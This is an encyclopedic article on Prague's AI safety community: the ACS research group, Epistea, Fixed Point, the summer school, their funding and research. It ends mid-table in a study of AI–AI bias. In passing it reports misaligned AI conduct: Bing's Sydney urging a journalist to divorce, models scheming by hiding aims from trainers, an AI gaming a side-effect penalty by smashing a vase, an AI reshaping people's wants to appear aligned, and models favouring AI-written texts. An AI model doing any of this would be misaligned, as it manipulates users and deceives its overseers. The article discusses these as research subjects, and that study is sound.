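# Prague's AI Safety Community: the ACS Research Group, Epistea, Fixed Point and the Human-aligned AI Summer School

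## Prague's AI research institutions and the origins of its safety community

Since about 2018, Prague has had a small community working on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. It includes the Alignment of Complex Systems research group (ACS) at Charles University, the support organisation Epistea, the coworking space Fixed Point and the Human-aligned AI Summer School. The community's best-known work is the paper *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit of ACS, Raymond Douglas and others. It argues that as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state, they could lose their influence over all three, even without a sudden takeover by machines.

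AI alignment means making AI systems pursue what people want. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as people surviving but never again controlling their own affairs. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the most effective ways to do good. Many of its members came to AI by asking which large problems have too few people working on them. In its strategy for 2018, for example, the Czech Association for Effective Altruism argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's, could change humanity's future more than nuclear energy, and that there was little research on its safety relative to the stakes.

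Most AI researchers in Prague work on something else, and at institutions with far more money.

### Institutes, the city and a language model

The Czech Institute of Informatics, Robotics and Cybernetics (CIIRC) is part of the Czech Technical University (CTU). Its departments cover AI, industrial informatics, and robotics and machine perception. According to an undated profile on the website Futern, it was founded in 2013 and has more than 260 staff. The institute's *CIIRC staff meeting* (2026) reports a 2025 budget of about CZK 355 million, 72% of it from grants, with 33 national and 36 European projects under way. Much of its work produces prototypes that industrial partners have tested. The institute recently reported on software for welding without complex programming and a new centre for the safe deployment of humanoid robots. When the Czech Ministry of Education evaluated CTU, it gave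 an A to seven of the university's thirteen units, including CIIRC. According to the institute, the evaluators also criticised it for not yet being known worldwide for a particular technology and for basic research that lags behind its applied research.

Academics from CTU, Charles University and the Czech Academy of Sciences founded the association prg.ai in 2019, with a significant contribution from the City of Prague, according to prg.ai's *About us*. It aims to make Prague a European centre of AI, mostly through education and by bringing universities and companies together. One of its projects lets students of CTU and Charles University take AI courses at both. At the launch, CTU announced national targets for the next five years of five thousand AI researchers and developers, five hundred AI graduates and fifty new firms a year. The association has eight people in staff roles. According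 to *About us*, members pay between CZK 50,000 and 200,000 a year, depending on how many people they employ, and the city also provides financial support.

Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague coordinates OpenEuroLLM, which its *First year progress and next steps* (2026) describes as a consortium of 20 research institutions, companies and computing centres. The company AMD Silo AI is co-leader. In December 2026 the consortium released Prelude 9B, a language model with about nine billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). The partners trained it on roughly 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), using 1,024 graphics processors of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo (OpenEuroLLM, *Prelude 9B*). About 80% of the training mix is English, mathematics and code, and the rest is other European languages. The model's page gives the number of target languages as 36, while the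 announcement gives 35. Anyone may download the weights, the code and most of the training data under an open licence.

The Czech technology journalist Jan Sedlák, in *Evropa má vlastní AI model, vývoj vedli Češi. Je otevřený a zdarma*, put the project's budget at about CZK 860 million, mostly subsidies. According to Charles University, the European Commission funds the project through its Digital Europe programme, with co-financing from industry and national bodies, including the Czech education ministry. The university's documented contribution is coordinating the project, which twenty partners shared, rather than building the model.

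Prelude is a base model, so it only predicts the next token. OpenEuroLLM warns against deploying it as a chatbot in this state because it has had no instruction tuning, alignment or safety filtering. "Alignment" here means further training that makes a model follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. ACS researchers use the word much more broadly, applying it to economies, cultures and states as well as machines.

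### Responsible AI and existential risk

Prague's universities are mostly concerned with AI's immediate risks. In Czech Radio's *Matematika je pod brutálním útokem AI* (2026), Michal Pěchouček, an AI researcher who presented prg.ai's aims at its launch and is now rector of CTU, said that universities must still teach students what an algorithm is, even though machines now write the programs, and that one AI will soon be checking assignments written by another. Social scientists at Charles University lead CZDEMOS4AI, a project on AI and democracy to which the Czech Technology Agency has given CZK 125 million until the end of 2029, according to the university's *Artificial intelligence at the service of citizens* (2025). The project is building four assistants, one each for education, media and security, law, and mental health. prg.ai's article *Local, verifiable, under human oversight* presents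 trustworthiness in this project as helping people make decisions based on good data while they keep the final say. ELLIS Alicante's *ELLIS Workshop on Safe and Secure Artificial Intelligence*, which a Prague unit of the European research network ELLIS co-organised in May 2026, had a similar scope, covering privacy, safety, trust, bias and interpretability.

Responsible AI in Prague, an open community with its core team in CTU's computer science department, is closer to the subject of existential risk. According to the department's *Responsible AI in Prague*, assistant professor Gustav Šír and three doctoral students run the community. In its introduction, Responsible AI in Prague (2023) listed "safety and alignment" as one of seven areas of interest, along with fairness, governance, trustworthiness, privacy and security, environmental impact, and the philosophy of mind and values.

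In *RAI in Prague*, Krutský (2023), one of the doctoral students, compared these areas on a diagram with two axes, one for how soon the problems would be felt and the other for whether the field offers technical or political solutions. He placed safety on the technical side and towards the long term, because its researchers care about existential threats. Ethics and fairness deal with harm that is happening now. He wrote that people in AI ethics have accused safety researchers of distracting the public from important issues, and that safety researchers have tended to find fairness less pressing. He thought this animosity was unconstructive and expected that some tools would serve both fields.

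Explainability, the study of why a model gave a particular answer, is a plausible example of such a tool and the group's main line of research. A method that traces which facts drove a decision could help a rejected loan applicant contest it, and could also help an engineer notice that a model is pursuing something its makers never intended. Responsible AI in Prague has presented a framework for assessing explanation methods at a KU Leuven conference on large-scale AI risks. The overlap is in methods more than in questions. Researchers can measure whether a lending model treats two groups alike, but they can't run an equivalent test for a permanent loss of human control, so work on existential risk relies on argument, formal models and experiments with systems weaker than the ones that raise the concern.

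### Czech effective altruism

The safety community began outside these institutions. Prague readers of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk, set up the Czech Association for Effective Altruism in the second half of 2016, with help from Czechs in the EA groups at Oxford and Harvard. Its first conference, held that year, drew 122 people, and the association grew from three founders to 15 members while organising it.

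Low Czech wages shaped what the association did next. Effective altruists in Britain and America often took well-paid jobs so they could give away much of their salary. The association saw little point in this in the Czech Republic, where a very good PhD in mathematics or computer science might earn as little as 800 euros a month. Cheap skilled labour made the country a good place to do research, and low venue costs made it a good place to hold events. In 2017 the association handled the logistics of two workshops for the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Californian organisation that teaches methods of clearer thinking. Sixty people from many countries attended. The organisers later counted at least seven participants who worked on AI safety or were changing careers towards AI safety or existential risk, but did not say how many would have done so anyway.

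In its 2018 strategy, the association planned a summer school on AGI safety and promised to explore creating a new research institution for existential risk and AI safety, ideally with academic partners. ACS, which was new in 2022, closely fits that description. The association put the cost of all its 2018 projects at CZK 500,000.

Prague also hosted the second AI Safety Camp, on 4–14 October 2018. Linda Linsefors had conceived the camp while looking for other people to do safety research with. Participants formed teams around topics they had proposed, studied together online for some weeks, and then spent about ten days working in person. The camp had no teachers and was for people who already accepted the case for alignment research and wanted to start. The first edition, in Gran Canaria that April, brought together five teams and cost €11,572. Within a month, one team had won funding to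 continue and at least two participants had changed their career plans. Most of the original organisers were exhausted, so former participants and the Czech Association for Effective Altruism ran the October camp. The association later listed it among its completed projects, together with an AI Safety Research Program.

*HLAI 2018 Field Report* (2018), a visitor's account of a Prague conference on human-level AI, described the city as "rapidly becoming a hub for effective altruists in Europe". One account dates the group's shared workplace to about 2017, while the organisers of the Prague Fall Season, a programme of events and residencies in autumn 2022, traced their room in the Dharmasala teahouse to 2016.

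The same organisers estimated that about 20 people worked full-time in or with organisations they considered high-impact, and that about a hundred belonged to the wider EA and rationalist circles. A commenter on their announcement who knew the city estimated that around 15 people worked full-time on EA and long-term projects. Both full-time figures are rough estimates by insiders, and both include people at organisations such as the forecasting platform Metaculus and ALLFED, which studies how to feed the world after a catastrophe. The number working on AI safety must have been smaller. The organisers also thought Prague's community was as large as any in continental Europe, but a reader from Berlin replied that a quick headcount there had found more than 30 full-time people.

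### Jan Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak

The researchers Jan Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak link this early period to ACS. Kulveit took a doctorate in physics at Charles University and worked on complex networks. According to his profile at MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, he organised the 2017 CFAR workshops, then studied AI alignment and existential risk as a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford before co-founding ACS. Gavenčiak is a computer scientist with a background in graph theory, algorithms and game theory. He worked at Charles University, ETH Zurich, CTU and Google before turning to alignment as an independent researcher on an EA grant.

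In 2020 both men put much of their effort into the pandemic. Kulveit co-founded Epidemic Forecasting, a project that modelled the spread of Covid and advised governments, and Gavenčiak, Monrad and colleagues (2021) list it as an affiliation for both. Kulveit has described the detour as an experiment, arguing that people who work on existential risk rarely find out whether they were right, whereas an epidemic forecast can be checked within weeks. He was fairly confident that the work had improved at least one country's policy during at least one wave, but this is his own judgement and hard to verify.

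*Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19* (Brauner, Mindermann et al., 2020), published in *Science* with Gavenčiak and Kulveit among its nineteen authors, examined which restrictions had slowed the first wave in 41 countries. The team inferred daily infections from reported cases and deaths, then used them to infer the reproduction number, the average number of people whom one infected person infects. They related that number to the measures in force on each day. The method can separate the effects of different measures only because governments imposed them at different times and in different orders.

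Limiting gatherings to ten people was associated with a 42% fall in the reproduction number (95% interval 17 to 60%), and closing schools and universities together with a 38% fall (16 to 54%). Adding a stay-at-home order to all the other measures was associated with a further fall of only 13%, with an interval that included zero. On the median estimates, closing schools, universities and high-risk businesses and limiting gatherings to ten would have reduced the reproduction number from an average of 3.3 to about 0.97 (3.3 × 0.62 × 0.82 × 0.58), just below the threshold of 1 under which an epidemic shrinks. The broad ranking of the measures stayed the same across 206 variations of the model and data. The data were observational, however, and other changes in behaviour could account for part of the effects. Both men also co-wrote *Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions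 against the resurgence of COVID-19* (Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues, 2021), which studied the resurgence of cases in Europe.

### Links between the two worlds

Few links between Prague's safety community and its mainstream AI research are on record, and the clearest are through individual researchers. Gavenčiak worked at CTU's AI centre and in Charles University's department of applied mathematics. Kulveit has a doctorate from Charles University, where ACS is based at the Center for Theoretical Study. Hajič, who leads OpenEuroLLM, works elsewhere in the university, at the Faculty of Mathematics and Physics.

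The association planned a workshop on university premises for the summer of 2017 that would have brought together AGI safety researchers and academics working on nearer-term problems, such as inputs designed to fool a machine-learning system. Some senior researchers were interested, but they were too busy with their own grants and groups to act as partners, so the organisers turned to the CFAR workshops instead. The 2018 summer school had a university's backing, but the AI Safety Camp two months later did not.

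In *Kick-off presentation, mapping efforts towards Responsible AI in Prague*, Šír, Němeček and colleagues (2023) invited people from AI ethics and AI safety to put their differences aside. More than 50 people came to the seminar that followed. But the event summaries on Responsible AI in Prague's *Events* page, which run from that seminar to a workshop in October 2026, don't mention ACS or Epistea, and prg.ai lists nobody from either organisation among its people.

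They also have different funders. Czech and European public grants pay for most of CIIRC and OpenEuroLLM. The association hired its first full-time coordinator in 2018 with a grant from an American donor. The Centre for Effective Altruism, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and a few private donors funded the first AI Safety Camp, and the unspent money went to the second camp, in Prague.

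## Epistea, Fixed Point and the summer school

Epistea connects Prague's safety community with donors abroad. When a donor supports ACS, for example, the grant goes to Epistea, which makes the payments and keeps the accounts. This arrangement, in which one organisation handles another project's money, contracts and accounts, is usually called fiscal sponsorship.

According to Epistea's *Announcing a new organization*, from May 2023, Jan Kulveit and a few collaborators founded Epistea in 2019 to study and teach rationality. That summer they ran an experimental workshop on how groups reason. They planned more workshops for 2020, but then the pandemic came and most of the original staff moved on. In 2022 Irena Kotíková was looking for a fiscal sponsor for her own projects, and she and Kulveit decided to rebuild Epistea as an umbrella organisation under her leadership. Kulveit returned to the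 original theme in March 2025, when he and Anna Gajdova announced an experimental summer workshop on collective cognition.

The new Epistea offered fiscal sponsorship, administration (travel, visas, reimbursements) and event organisation. Kotíková led four full-time staff and four contractors. They ran the coworking space Fixed Point, the Prague Fall Season and the Epistea Residency, and supported three other projects: ACS, the Human-aligned AI Summer School (HAAISS), and PIBBSS, a programme that brings researchers who study natural and social systems into AI safety. In 2023 Epistea had no institutional funding. It relied on money for particular projects and overhead fees from the projects it served, an arrangement it called "not ideal", and was looking for a long-term funder.

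### Donors and grants

The community's best-documented source of money is the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which collects applications and advises wealthy donors, chiefly Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, on which to fund. It recommended the following grants for ACS, for Epistea itself and for other projects with Epistea as the receiving charity.

| Year | ACS | Epistea and its other projects |
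|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $425,000 | – |
| 2023 | $243,500 | Epistea $229,000; PIBBSS $186,000 |
| 2024 | $64,000 | AI Futures Project $505,000; Sentinel $131,000; Simplex $74,000 |
| 2025 | $400,000 | Live Theory $58,000; Amplifying AI Safety $30,000 |
| 2026 | $1,352,000 | Simplex $647,000; Petr Salaba $26,000; Groundless Alignment $16,000 |

Tallinn also made matching pledges, which he pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. ACS could receive up to $306,000 more for 2025 and $228,000 for 2026, and Live Theory up to $70,000 for 2025. For 2023, the table uses the full amounts from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023). The fund's main list gives lower figures for that year, $58,000 for ACS and $189,000 for Epistea, because it leaves out the first instalment from Lightspeed Grants. Lightspeed was a parallel process with different assessors that Tallinn also largely funded.

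The Survival and Flourishing Fund designed its grant process to favour projects that at least one assessor is excited about over those that everyone finds acceptable, so these grants don't mean that a panel of experts agreed on the merits of ACS. Each assessor states how much good additional money would do at each applicant, and an algorithm lets the assessors take turns allocating funds by those values. The assessors then discuss the results and revise their numbers, while the donors decide how much to defer to each of them.

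ACS's recommended grants come to about $2.5 million over five years, excluding matching pledges, and more than half of that is from 2026. The increase followed the publication of *Gradual Disempowerment*, but it may be due as much to the growth of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund expected to distribute $63.6 million in its main 2026 round, three times the total for the round in late 2023. ACS's share of the total also roughly doubled between the two rounds, to about 2%. Tallinn was the only donor behind the fund's grants to ACS until 2026, when Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, contributed $622,000.

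Some of Epistea's clients are based outside Prague. The largest in 2024 was the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group that later published the scenario *AI 2027*. Other clients include Simplex, which studies how neural networks represent the world, and Sentinel, which watches for signs of global catastrophes. By 2025 the AI Futures Project and PIBBSS were receiving their SFF grants through charities of their own. Such departures are a risk for Epistea because it relies partly on overhead fees, which it loses when a project outgrows its sponsorship.

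### Fixed Point and the Prague Fall Season

In 2022 Epistea opened Fixed Point, a five-storey house at Koperníkova 6 in the Vinohrady district, near Grébovka park. According to Epistea's *Announcing the Prague community space*, the house had up to 50 desks, a common room for 60 people, two large kitchens, a garden, a small gym, a nap room and a guesthouse with up to ten beds. The name comes from mathematics, where a fixed point of a function is a value the function leaves unchanged. Theorems about such points appear in almost every field people in the house worked on.

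The house was the base for the first Prague Fall Season, from September to December 2022. Its organisers had just run a conference for effective altruists in Prague and wanted to sustain the energy of that weekend for 12 weeks. Funding seemed easy to find. One likely source was the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt that November. The season centred on a residency of up to three months. According to *Prague Fall Season* (2022), residents received a stipend, a desk and reimbursement for travel and accommodation. The season also included four CFAR workshops on clearer thinking, each four and a half days long.

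Epistea (2023) counted 25 long-term residents and over 300 international visitors, and Epistea gave a figure of 350 visitors when it announced the coworking space. Kotíková later reported 27 residents, who stayed about nine weeks on average, and about 150 other visitors whom the staff had tracked. The CFAR workshops had 137 participants, and about 357 people joined the season's online chat. The figure of 350 therefore probably includes many people who came for a single event. At its busiest, the house held 55 to 60 people, slightly more than the number of desks.

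The organisers had decided on the season only in May and were launching a programme, an organisation and a building at the same time. Kotíková said afterwards that they were always neglecting one of the three and that residents had wanted clearer expectations.

For the 2023 season, from 1 September to 10 December, Epistea narrowed the scope to existential security, rationality and epistemics (how people form beliefs and judge evidence), and asked visitors to share the cost of the house. The new ten-week residency was for teams of three to five people, each working at least 20 hours a week on a concrete result such as a paper, a workshop or course materials. Its main subject was how people reason, individually and in groups, and alignment projects were welcome only if they also advanced that subject. Suggested topics ranged from the mathematics of cooperation to an AI aid for "double crux",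 a technique in which two people look for the belief their disagreement depends on. Epistea's *New wind in rationality's sails* gave a planned size of 20 to 30 participants, and shortly before the start the organisers expected 30.

Epistea also began to replace the subsidy for the house with paid membership. A dedicated desk cost €880 a month, a price based on the monthly cost of running the house, and included lunch, snacks, meeting rooms and access at any hour. Fifty members paying the full rate would have brought in €44,000 a month. But €880 was more than some Czech researchers with doctorates had earned in a month a few years earlier. Epistea offered discounts and invoiced employers where it could, and it was still seeking long-term donors for the space. In May 2023 it committed to keeping the house open for the rest of that year. It is unclear whether Fixed Point still operates in 2026.

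### The debate over hubs

The announcement of the first Fall Season started an argument about whether effective altruists should fund new hubs. One reader commented that hubs are useful because people who work near each other have more ideas and start more projects, but that if donors fund several hubs and each uses the money to attract people from the others, the efforts cancel out. The reader compared this to American states outbidding one another for the same companies, and suggested giving residencies first to people who had no hub. They doubted that Prague was doing much harm of this kind, since a smaller hub would mostly attract people from nearby and people who were moving around anyway.

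A commenter who knew the Prague community replied that the city already had a hub. It had a coworking space earlier than almost anywhere else, but the members had focused on their work and done little to advertise it. In the commenter's view, the season mainly made outsiders aware of the existing hub. The commenter also argued that one giant hub would be fragile. For instance, if effective altruism became a target in America's culture wars, a movement concentrated in America would suffer from both the hostility and its own members' reactions to it.

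The reply doesn't fully meet the objection, because an established community can still compete for people, and the season paid residents to come. The stronger defence is that most of them were not being asked to move. One applicant, who led a small group far from any hub, wrote that the attraction was spending some time among other effective altruists, not settling in Prague. A participant in the 2022 season called Fixed Point the best office they had worked in, and had been travelling between such places ever since. Epistea's attendance figures can't settle the matter because they don't show where the residents came from, where they went next or what they would have done otherwise.

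### The Human-aligned AI Summer School

The summer school is older than both the rebuilt Epistea and Fixed Point. The first school took place in August 2018 and centred on lectures by senior researchers, unlike the AI Safety Camp that October. The second and third followed at irregular intervals. The school has been annual since 2024, with the fourth held on 17–20 July 2024, the fifth on 22–25 July 2025 and the sixth on 13–16 July 2026.

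The format has changed little in recent years. Over four days, participants attend lectures, small workshops and expert panels, and have time to discuss possible projects. The Human-Aligned AI Summer School (2024) was for doctoral students, machine-learning researchers outside academia and talented students. It assumed an understanding of current machine learning and taught approaches and frameworks more than the latest results. In 2025 the organisers particularly tried to reach people with a strong technical background who were new to alignment. The Human-Aligned AI Summer School (2025) still had places and some funding for participants in late June, less than a month before it began.

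The teaching has changed much more. *Human-Aligned AI Summer School*, an attendee's summary of the first school, covers about 15 hours of talks but leaves some out. Daniel Filan lectured on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal that best explains a person's behaviour. The answer depends on how rational one assumes people to be. For example, a program that assumed perfect play would infer that the loser of a chess game had wanted to lose. In a variant called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and an AI play a game in which both are scored by how well the person's goals are met, so the person has a reason to teach the AI as well as to act. In a similar game, the AI has a reason to let people switch it off.

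Daniel Braun approached human irrationality by measuring the effort that thinking takes. In his framework, the effort of narrowing a set of options B to a smaller set A is proportional to the information gained, −log₂ P(A|B). Picking one of 1,024 equally likely options gains 10 bits, while ruling out half of them gains only one. A mind with limited resources therefore has to weigh the benefit of a better choice against the effort of finding it.

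Victoria Krakovna spoke about side effects. A simple way to discourage them, penalising an AI for every difference between the actual world and the world as it would have been if the AI had done nothing, can backfire. An AI rewarded for saving a falling vase could catch it, collect the reward and then smash it to avoid the penalty, since the vase would have broken anyway. Krakovna's measure, relative reachability, penalises an AI for making states of the world harder to reach than they would be by default, and it led to safe behaviour in small simulated worlds. But if the default is a world in which the vase falls, smashing it is still not penalised. The attendee listed how to define the default as an open question.

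Nearly all of this concerned idealised agents with explicit goals. Eight years later the subject was mostly language models that people already use. The plan for the 2026 Human-Aligned AI Summer School, which Gajdova, Tomáš Gavenčiak, Vojta Kovařík and Kulveit announced on 20 May, had five topics. One was how developers train a model after it has learned to predict text, including shaping its character and rewarding it for answers that a program can check. Another was how to understand models, either by tracing the computations inside them or by studying their behaviour much as a psychologist would. A third was whether different capable systems come to represent the world in similar ways. If they do, human concepts might be easier to find inside a machine.

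The school also planned to reassess each of the classic arguments for AI risk against a decade of evidence. One of these concerned scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from the people training it. The last topic was the alignment of complex systems, or what it means to align AI that is part of a world with people, institutions and other AI systems. This is ACS's research programme, and the Human-Aligned AI Summer School had already taught a version of it in 2024, when it asked whose wishes an AI should follow if many people have a stake in what it does.

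The school's effect on its participants has not been measured. Its announcements from 2024 to 2026 describe whom the organisers hoped to attract, but don't report how many earlier participants went on to work on alignment. Even a count would be hard to interpret, because the school selects people already interested in the subject.

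## What the Alignment of Complex Systems group studies

Jan Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak announced ACS in 2022 as an academic research group with a nonprofit alongside it. The group is based at Charles University's Center for Theoretical Study, a small institute with experts in fields from statistical physics and evolutionary biology to anthropology. The founders wanted easy access to that expertise, and they thought academic norms of criticism would benefit the group. They could also supervise master's and doctoral theses, so students could work on alignment without giving up an academic career. The nonprofit let them pay competitive salaries and act more flexibly than a university can.

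ACS started from the "alignment interface", a boundary between two systems with different goals, such as a developer and its AI or a company and the state. Most alignment research focuses on one interface and sets the rest aside. For instance, a researcher might try to align the first powerful AI with its developers and leave politics for that AI to sort out later. This works only if problems at different interfaces barely affect one another, but ACS thought there was a good chance that they interact strongly. If a company builds a very persuasive AI that does exactly what the company wants, the company has solved its own alignment problem, but the AI could still change elections and relations between states.

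ACS began with three research programmes: hierarchical agency, alignment with people whose wants conflict, and ecosystems of AI services.

### Hierarchical agency

Many agents are made of other agents. A company has goals and plans, and so do its employees. ACS calls the company a superagent and the employees subagents. In a 2024 podcast interview with Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit said he uses "agent" in a practical sense taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Something is an agent if describing it by its goals is short and efficient. "The cat is chasing the mouse" is far shorter than a physical description of the cat. By this test a country, a company, a person and perhaps a part of a person's mind can all be agents, and none of these levels is more real than the others.

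Game theory mostly describes agents on the same level, such as two companies bargaining or two countries threatening each other. ACS calls this "horizontal" and wants a "vertical" counterpart for the relation between a whole and its parts. Kulveit uses a cult to illustrate what is missing. The members lose much of their agency to the group, but they approve of what they are doing. A model that gives each person a utility function, a score for how much they want each outcome, will therefore show the members and the cult in agreement. The problem is that the cult changed what its members want, and the model takes those wants as given.

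Existing theories cover parts of this relation. Social choice theory describes how individual preferences combine into a collective decision or contract, but the result is not another agent. It also covers influence only from individuals to the group, so it can't easily describe a company's wish for more loyal employees. Models of markets and traders include influence in both directions but allow only a narrow range of interactions. Kulveit wants a theory that uses the same type of mathematical object at every level, with beliefs and goals that can concern the levels above and below. He hopes it could even define kindness between a superagent and its parts, as in a family that leaves its members more capable than they would be alone.

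One candidate is active inference, a theory from neuroscience. It holds that the brain constantly predicts what the senses will report and reduces its errors by correcting the prediction or acting to make it true. For example, someone who predicts that they will be holding a cup of tea can pick up the cup. Beliefs and goals then have the same mathematical form, which would suit a theory that treats every level alike. In *Predictive Minds*, a paper from December 2023, Kulveit compared language models with this picture of the brain. Language models also learn by predicting, but their output affects their later training data slowly, if at all, whereas a person who moves a hand sees the result at once. Kulveit considers active inference unfinished, and compares it to quantum mechanics in the 1920s.

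Some readers doubted that the field needs a new theory. One pointed out that organisational economics already applies game theory to firms and their employees, managers and contractors, though it hasn't found simple solutions. Another thought that several agents are a poor model of a single human mind, and that the idea is more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists.

Kulveit made the case again in November 2024, in a post written as a conversation with the AI model Claude. A reviewer on the Alignment Forum, a site where alignment researchers publish, disliked the format and wasn't entirely convinced by the hierarchical frame. But the reviewer agreed that researchers should know when they can treat a system of agents as one agent. If a person with inner conflicts could be treated this way, for example, alignment researchers might not need to worry about the conflicts.

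The reviewer also sketched a test in which a choice shows intent if some combination of beliefs and wants would make it the uniquely best choice. Suppose two agents can each pick heads, pick tails or toss a fair coin. If both toss, each may have intent individually, because tossing is the best policy against an opponent who can anticipate a definite pick. But the pair has no collective intent. Two tosses produce an even mixture of the four definite outcomes, and a mixture can't be better than the best outcome in it, so no set of wants would make it uniquely best for the pair. If each agent makes a definite pick, the pair can have intent too.

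Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) gave a much fuller answer to the same question in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. Like Kulveit, they start from prediction. They consider a group a collective agent if its joint behaviour can be predicted by treating it as rational and goal-directed. They compare a detailed causal model containing every member with a simpler one in which the group is a single agent. The simpler model is valid if changing the members has the same effect in the detailed model as the corresponding change to the group has in the simpler one.

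They proved that an actor-critic system, a common design in machine learning, passes this test in a simple one-step case. The critic's score depends on how accurately it predicts the reward for each action, and the actor's score is the reward the critic predicts. Although neither is scored on the reward itself, together they behave like one agent that maximises it.

Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries in which a total of 1,000 citizens voted on pollution levels. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new levels by treating each country as one agent. They compared these predictions with a baseline that always predicted the original levels. Their error was 88.6% lower than the baseline's with median voting and 95.0% lower with the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges voters for the losses their votes cause others. When a randomly chosen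 citizen decided for each country, the predictions were 9.3% worse than the baseline. In this deliberately simple model, how far a country behaves like one agent depends on its voting rule.

The paper supplies part of the theory ACS asked for. In the simulation, countries and citizens have utility functions of the same form, so both levels contain the same kind of object. But the simpler model replaces the members with the group, which leaves no obvious way to state what the group wants its members to become, so it can't yet describe what is wrong with a cult. Jørgensen and colleagues also leave a general theory of when collective agents emerge to future work. Their paper doesn't cite Kulveit's post, although Hammond was the lead author of a 2025 report on multi-agent risks that Kulveit and Gavenčiak co-wrote.

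### People with conflicting wants

ACS models a person H as a set of parts p_i, which want different things but share a picture of the world, and an aggregation rule Σ, such as voting, that combines those wants into a choice. Many proposals for aligning an AI with a person assume instead that the person has consistent preferences. In the ACS model, an alignment method is a function f that takes the whole person H and yields an aligned AI, f(H).

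Suppose such a person has three parts and must choose between X and Y. Two parts value X at 3 and Y at 2, and the third values X at 0 and Y at 9. If the parts vote, X wins by two to one. If their values are added, Y wins by 13 to 6. "Aligned with this person" therefore has no single meaning until someone chooses a rule for combining the parts' preferences, and ACS objects that many proposals choose one without saying so. Adding the values assumes that all the parts measure value on the same scale, which may not be true.

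An AI could also remove the conflict by changing the person. If it persuaded the first two parts to value Y at 4, both rules would pick Y. If it persuaded the third part to stop caring about Y, both would pick X. In either case, the AI would look better aligned. ACS's founders worried that, under some definitions of alignment, even a successfully aligned AI would have a reason to make people more consistent, and that this pressure could be dangerous.

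Kulveit's practical example is Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which tried to convince a New York Times journalist that his marriage was empty and he should get divorced. Kulveit accepts the usual view that this was a blatant failure. But he points out that the journalist got a famous story and that Microsoft had told the chatbot to be engaging, so the conversation satisfied some people's wants, though not those of Microsoft's PR department. Almost any behaviour would satisfy somebody's wants, so the example illustrates the ambiguity but doesn't explain why the chatbot wrote what it did.

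Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long ago proposed an answer called "coherent extrapolated volition", which says an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Kulveit doesn't consider this a solution, because nobody has written down the equations. These would have to specify how conflicting wants should change as a person learns, which is the part ACS finds hard.

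### Ecosystems of AI services

The third programme builds on the researcher Eric Drexler's idea of a world with many specialised AI services. ACS assumes that none of them is powerful enough to take over. The founders asked what forms such systems would evolve towards, and whether patterns among them could begin to pursue goals of their own.

For example, suppose thousands of AI services compete for customers, and developers copy the designs that keep customers longest. Designs that make people dependent will spread, even if no developer asked for dependence and no service has it as a goal. The market would count as an agent by Kulveit's definition if treating it as something that wants dependent customers predicted its behaviour well. The actor-critic system is a much smaller example of a whole pursuing something that neither of its parts pursues. In January 2024 ACS released InterLab, a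 toolkit for experiments on how several AI agents interact.

### Yudkowsky's objection

When ACS announced its agenda, Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach. He considered the interface between developers and a single AI far harder and more lethal than the others, and different in kind. For instance, he argued that the skills a lab needs to stop employees from selling its code don't help it build a very intelligent machine that doesn't kill everyone. He wrote that nobody had a plan for this technical problem. He suspected that people turned to governance and cooperation because these looked more solvable, then drew diagrams that made them seem relevant to the technical problem.

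Kulveit replied that he and Yudkowsky had different intuitions about progress. He said Yudkowsky imagined a sharp boundary between AI too weak to help with alignment and AI strong enough to kill everyone. Kulveit expected mostly continuous progress, so researchers with good methods for inspecting AI could slow down before reaching the most dangerous systems. He thought the most powerful AI would still be much weaker than the rest of the world, which would resist a takeover, so no developer could settle politics just by building it first. Politics would also change a great deal before AI reached human level. People would therefore have to align a whole ecosystem, and he thought good mathematics could help, as he believed it had helped prevent nuclear war.

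He doubted that any single observation would change either man's mind. One commenter objected that Kulveit had bundled together claims that could each be true without the others: that progress will be slow, that models that behave very differently also differ greatly inside, and that some AI can be weak enough to be safe yet strong enough to help with alignment. Another reader had reacted much as Yudkowsky did and said that continuity wasn't the crux.

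Kulveit's reply is a good reason to study the other interfaces, but it leaves much of the objection unanswered. Even if progress is gradual, developers could fail to align each new system, and a better understanding of companies or states wouldn't obviously help them. ACS's best answer is that one theory might cover both cases, because a trained model may contain competing goals, such as helping users and avoiding harm. But this depends on the vertical theory, which Kulveit still described as missing in November 2024.

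### An experiment on AI–AI bias

The group's work on mixed economies of people and AI has produced more concrete results. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), published in the journal *PNAS*, tested whether language models favour goods that a language model has described. Gavenčiak, Ada Böhm and Kulveit are among its six authors. For each of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, the team paired a human-written text with a model-written one and asked a model to recommend one of the two.

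The researchers tried to keep the content equal. For products, GPT-4 first reduced the human advertisement to a list of features, and a model then wrote a new advertisement from the title and the list. For papers, models wrote abstracts from the full text, with a length limit because they otherwise wrote two to three times as much as the human authors. The film summaries are a weaker test because the models wrote them from the title and year alone, so they could differ from the human summaries in content as well as style.

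The team used five models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B, both to write texts and to choose between them. A model might prefer AI text because it is better rather than out of bias, so the team also asked people to make the same choices without telling them who had written what. They reasoned that real signs of quality should influence people too, and counted only the difference between people's and models' preferences as bias.

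| Items | Writer of the AI text | People choosing the AI text | Models choosing the AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
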